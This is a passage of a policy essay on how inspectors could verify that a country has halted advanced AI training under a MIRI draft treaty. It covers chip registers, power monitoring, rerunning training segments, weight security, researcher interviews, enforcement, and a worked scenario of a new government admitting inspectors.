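1. Owners report their clusters to the government, which sends an international technical body a list of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers.
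2. Investigators compare the list with the sales records of chip makers and server companies.
3. Inspectors visit the sites. Large data centres stay where they are, under monitoring, and the government moves the chips from small clusters into a manageable number of monitored buildings.
4. The government updates the list every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. It may destroy broken ones only under supervision, so that nobody can report a working chip as scrap.

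Outsiders can look for undeclared sites by their electricity use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts even before cooling, and the power lines are visible in satellite images. Aluminium smelters use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check that none has been converted into a data centre. Satellites work well for detecting clusters of 10,000 chips or more and less reliably for clusters of about 1,000. They can't detect clusters of 100, so inspectors have to rely on records, interviews and informants to find those. Records also have gaps, and the draft's commentary estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

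The commentary also gives a timetable, which starts with the largest clusters because they could break the limit fastest.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When it should be on the register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For the cluster sizes in the table, the deadline is roughly the time needed to complete a banned run. The match is worse for sizes in between. A cluster of 9,000 chips could complete several banned runs before day 10. The treaty's text is stricter than the timetable, since it gives countries only 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster.

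The precedents for a register come from other weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms under the START I treaty of 1991, and hundreds of on-site inspections followed in its first few years. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to watch nuclear sites. These precedents are good evidence that rivals will accept inspection, but they don't show that inspectors could find a few hundred chips in a warehouse.

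### What the chips are running

Even a complete register doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues divide the problem in two: inspectors have to check that the declared work was what its owner claims, and that the chips did no other work. For a training run, the check could go like this:

1. The operator hands over the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different points in training.
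2. Inspectors choose segments at random and rerun them on separate chips that both sides trust, to see whether they get approximately the same results.
3. Sensors in the data centre record measurements such as power use. If the declared jobs took suspiciously long, or the chips used more power than those jobs needed, something else may have been running.

The separate chips could also ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe between inspection and exposure. The inspecting side would supply and secure the chips, while the inspected side would control everything that left the building. The inspected side could then have a secret model checked without revealing much more than the verdict. This would protect the model but would not hide where the data centres are. Baker and colleagues point out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the risk of attack.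 But a successor without nuclear weapons would lack the superpowers' ability to retaliate.

Operators might evade these checks by forging records of training that never took place, and small jobs could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. Another approach is to have chips sign a tamper-resistant record of their own activity. The UK's AI Security Institute has used existing versions of this technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Those partners were willing, however, and such chips have a mixed security record at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably evade all the technical methods until researchers had made substantial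 progress on them.

A successor who wants outsiders to believe her quickly can switch the chips off, because it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a building has no power than to reconstruct a training run. The MIRI draft requires switching chips off whenever inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. The country would then lose the AI services that ran on them. Connecting the chips with slower cables instead would hinder training but preserve more of those services, because training by the methods of 2025 requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does.

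### Who has the weights

A government cannot prove that the weights are gone by destroying storage drives in front of inspectors or showing them its computer logs, because someone may have copied the weights before the inspectors arrived and altered the logs afterwards. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips partly because stored data takes up so little space. Barnett and Scher included the security of weights among about 400 research questions they listed in 2025.

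Securing the weights may be better than deleting them. If the developers had encrypted the model so that only specially designed chips could read it, a stolen copy would be useless on other hardware. Baker and colleagues think that such chips might one day allow outsiders to confirm that a model had stayed contained. But the method would have to be in place before anyone made an unprotected copy, so a successor who took over an ordinary programme would be too late to use it.

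The MIRI draft largely gives up on controlling copies. Its commentary counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many are public, so governments can't prevent people from using them. But governments could prevent anyone from improving these models much, because that takes a lot of computation.

This is enough if the existing models are fairly harmless. The draft's commentary argued in August 2025 that just running the models of the time didn't obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. That judgement is now dated, because AI companies use their models for far more of their own research. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more invasive inspection. A successor who stops a project before its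 model is finished therefore has a much easier claim to prove than one who inherits the finished model.

### Where the staff have gone

Inspectors can ask what researchers are doing now, even though they can't erase what the researchers know. The MIRI draft proposes interviews with people who used to do restricted work, checks on where they are employed, and permanent auditors in organisations that might restart it. Its commentary estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. Keeping track of a few hundred people is feasible, especially if they have good jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994, took this approach with former Soviet weapons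 scientists by paying them to do peaceful research.

The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, so a successor could allow it at once, but its effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose that each person in a secret project has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 50 people, the chance that at least one does so is about 64 per cent. With five people it is about 10 per cent. (These figures are invented, and a careful government would choose people whose chance was below 2 per cent.)

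Interviews have a similar weakness, because they work only if interviewees can't lie convincingly. The draft lets the researchers' own government supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, but this supervision may also discourage honest answers. After a violent removal, some researchers would probably hate the old leadership and talk freely, while others would see any help to foreigners as treason. Iranian scientists, whose colleagues Israel killed in 2025, would have good reason to keep their names off a list.

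### Why monitoring chips may be enough for a time

A few brilliant researchers with a hidden copy of the weights would still need a great many chips to train a much more capable model. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the draft's limit. A hundred would take about four months, but they would take more than 30 years to complete a training run a hundred times that size. Inspectors who can rule out large hidden clusters can therefore rule out large training runs, even if they never find the weights.

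Better methods weaken this argument every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the clusters that inspectors had to find would shrink at the same rate. A level of ability that took 1,000 chips at the start would take about 333 after one year, 37 after three and one or two after six. By then inspectors would have to search homes and offices, which Scher and colleagues consider morally wrong even if it were possible.

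Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The draft therefore bans research into training more efficiently or across many scattered sites. This ban is the hardest part of the agreement to check, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of that research. Baker and colleagues doubt that states could hold back any particular level of AI indefinitely. They think verification is more useful for monitoring the most advanced work while governments prepare defences. Even if a successor complied perfectly, a government would therefore find the halt harder to check over time.

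### What happens if the work restarts

Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation, which the other must give within five days. It can then request a surprise inspection, and the suspected country has to open the site within 24 hours. But every member of the governing council must agree to the inspection, and the only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft lets both continue to spy on each other, and in practice each would have to rely on that.

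If a country persists, the others can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its AI hardware. They must stop once inspectors confirm that the threat has gone, and they may not use these measures as a pretext for regime change, so the draft treaty rules out removal as an aim. It justifies the attacks as self-defence, which most international lawyers would probably object to for the reasons they gave over Iran.

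The draft relies mainly on denying chips and chipmaking machines to countries that refuse to join. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter and detect holdouts. This would work less well against a country with its own chip industry.

Inspectors are also better at uncovering secret work than at stopping open defiance. Because the draft leaves chips in place, a government could expel the inspectors and start a large training run almost immediately. If countries had destroyed their chips and dismantled the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would also lose every peaceful use of AI. A country leaving the agreement must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, but a government that has decided to cheat may ignore these requirements.

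Outsiders could ask for one of two stronger options, mentioned in the draft's commentary, that would also bind later governments. Countries could fit their clusters with switches that let a foreign government shut them down permanently, or move key equipment to a third country. Accepting either would make a successor's promise more believable, because she would be giving up more than her own freedom to restart, but it would also make her position at home more dangerous.

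### A new government opens its doors

Suppose a new government takes over a country with one leading AI company. It admits inspectors, gives them a list of 200,000 chips and says it has deleted the weights. The times in the first two rows below are from the MIRI draft's timetable, which assumes inspectors have already prepared. The other times are rough guesses.

| Claim | How inspectors would check it | How soon | Doubt that remains |
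| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The largest data centres have stopped | Visit them and confirm that the power is off | Day 1 | Very little, while inspectors stay |
| The chip list is complete | Compare it with sales records, electricity use and interviews | Day 10 for clusters over 1,000 chips, day 100 for those over 100 | Smuggled chips and small clusters |
| Chips still running do only permitted work | Rerun samples and measure power | Months or years, because much of the equipment needs developing | Forged records and small jobs |
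| The weights are gone | Destroy known copies and question staff | Days for known copies | Nobody can ever rule out another copy |
| The researchers have stopped | Interviews and employment records | Weeks for the most important people | Small secret groups, and everything they remember |
| The government controls the programme | Visit military and company sites without warning | As soon as it allows visits | Whether the next government will agree |

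Suppose sales records show that buyers in the country received 215,000 chips, of which 15,000 are missing. Inspectors trace 14,000 of these to scrapyards and foreign buyers. The remaining 1,000 are about half a per cent of the chips sold, but they could complete a banned run in 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take them more than three years. Whether these chips matter depends on how large a run would have to be to cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

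Deleting the weights would make part of the inspectors' job harder, because they need saved copies of the model to rerun parts of its training and find out how far the project had got. An honest government that deleted everything in a hurry would destroy evidence in its own favour. It would do better to seal the copies it knew about and let inspectors examine them before deleting them.

After about 100 days, outsiders could be fairly confident that no very large training run was under way, but they would have much less reason to be sure that nobody was running the old model in secret. Baker and colleagues warn against averaging these results, because a cheat will choose the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching cheating in a declared data centre but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, a careful cheat will build a hidden one, so the expected-harm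 model should use 40 per cent for *d*, the chance of detection.

### Would the old government have done as well?

If the previous government had accepted the same inspectors, they would have found the same chips and meter readings. That government might have been easier to check than its successor, because it knew where everything was. A successor may hand over an incomplete list in good faith because the people who knew about a secret site have fled. Inspectors would then have to reconstruct what happened while nobody was monitoring the programme, as with Iran's missing uranium.

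A successor's main advantage is that she has less reason to protect her predecessor's secrets, as in Syria. Something similar could happen with an AI programme if a ruler signed an agreement and then broke it by building a secret data centre. He might resist inspection for as long as he stayed in office because he feared punishment, even if he no longer cared about the project.

In such a case, only a change of authority would make inspection possible, if two conditions held. The ruler's refusal would have to be final, even if outsiders offered him protection from attack and punishment. His successor would have to be willing to open the sites and able to make the army and the company comply. Outsiders could learn a good deal about whether the ruler's refusal was final by making the offer. They could learn much less about the successor's willingness and ability before she took office, especially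 if she had to hide her views from the ruler.
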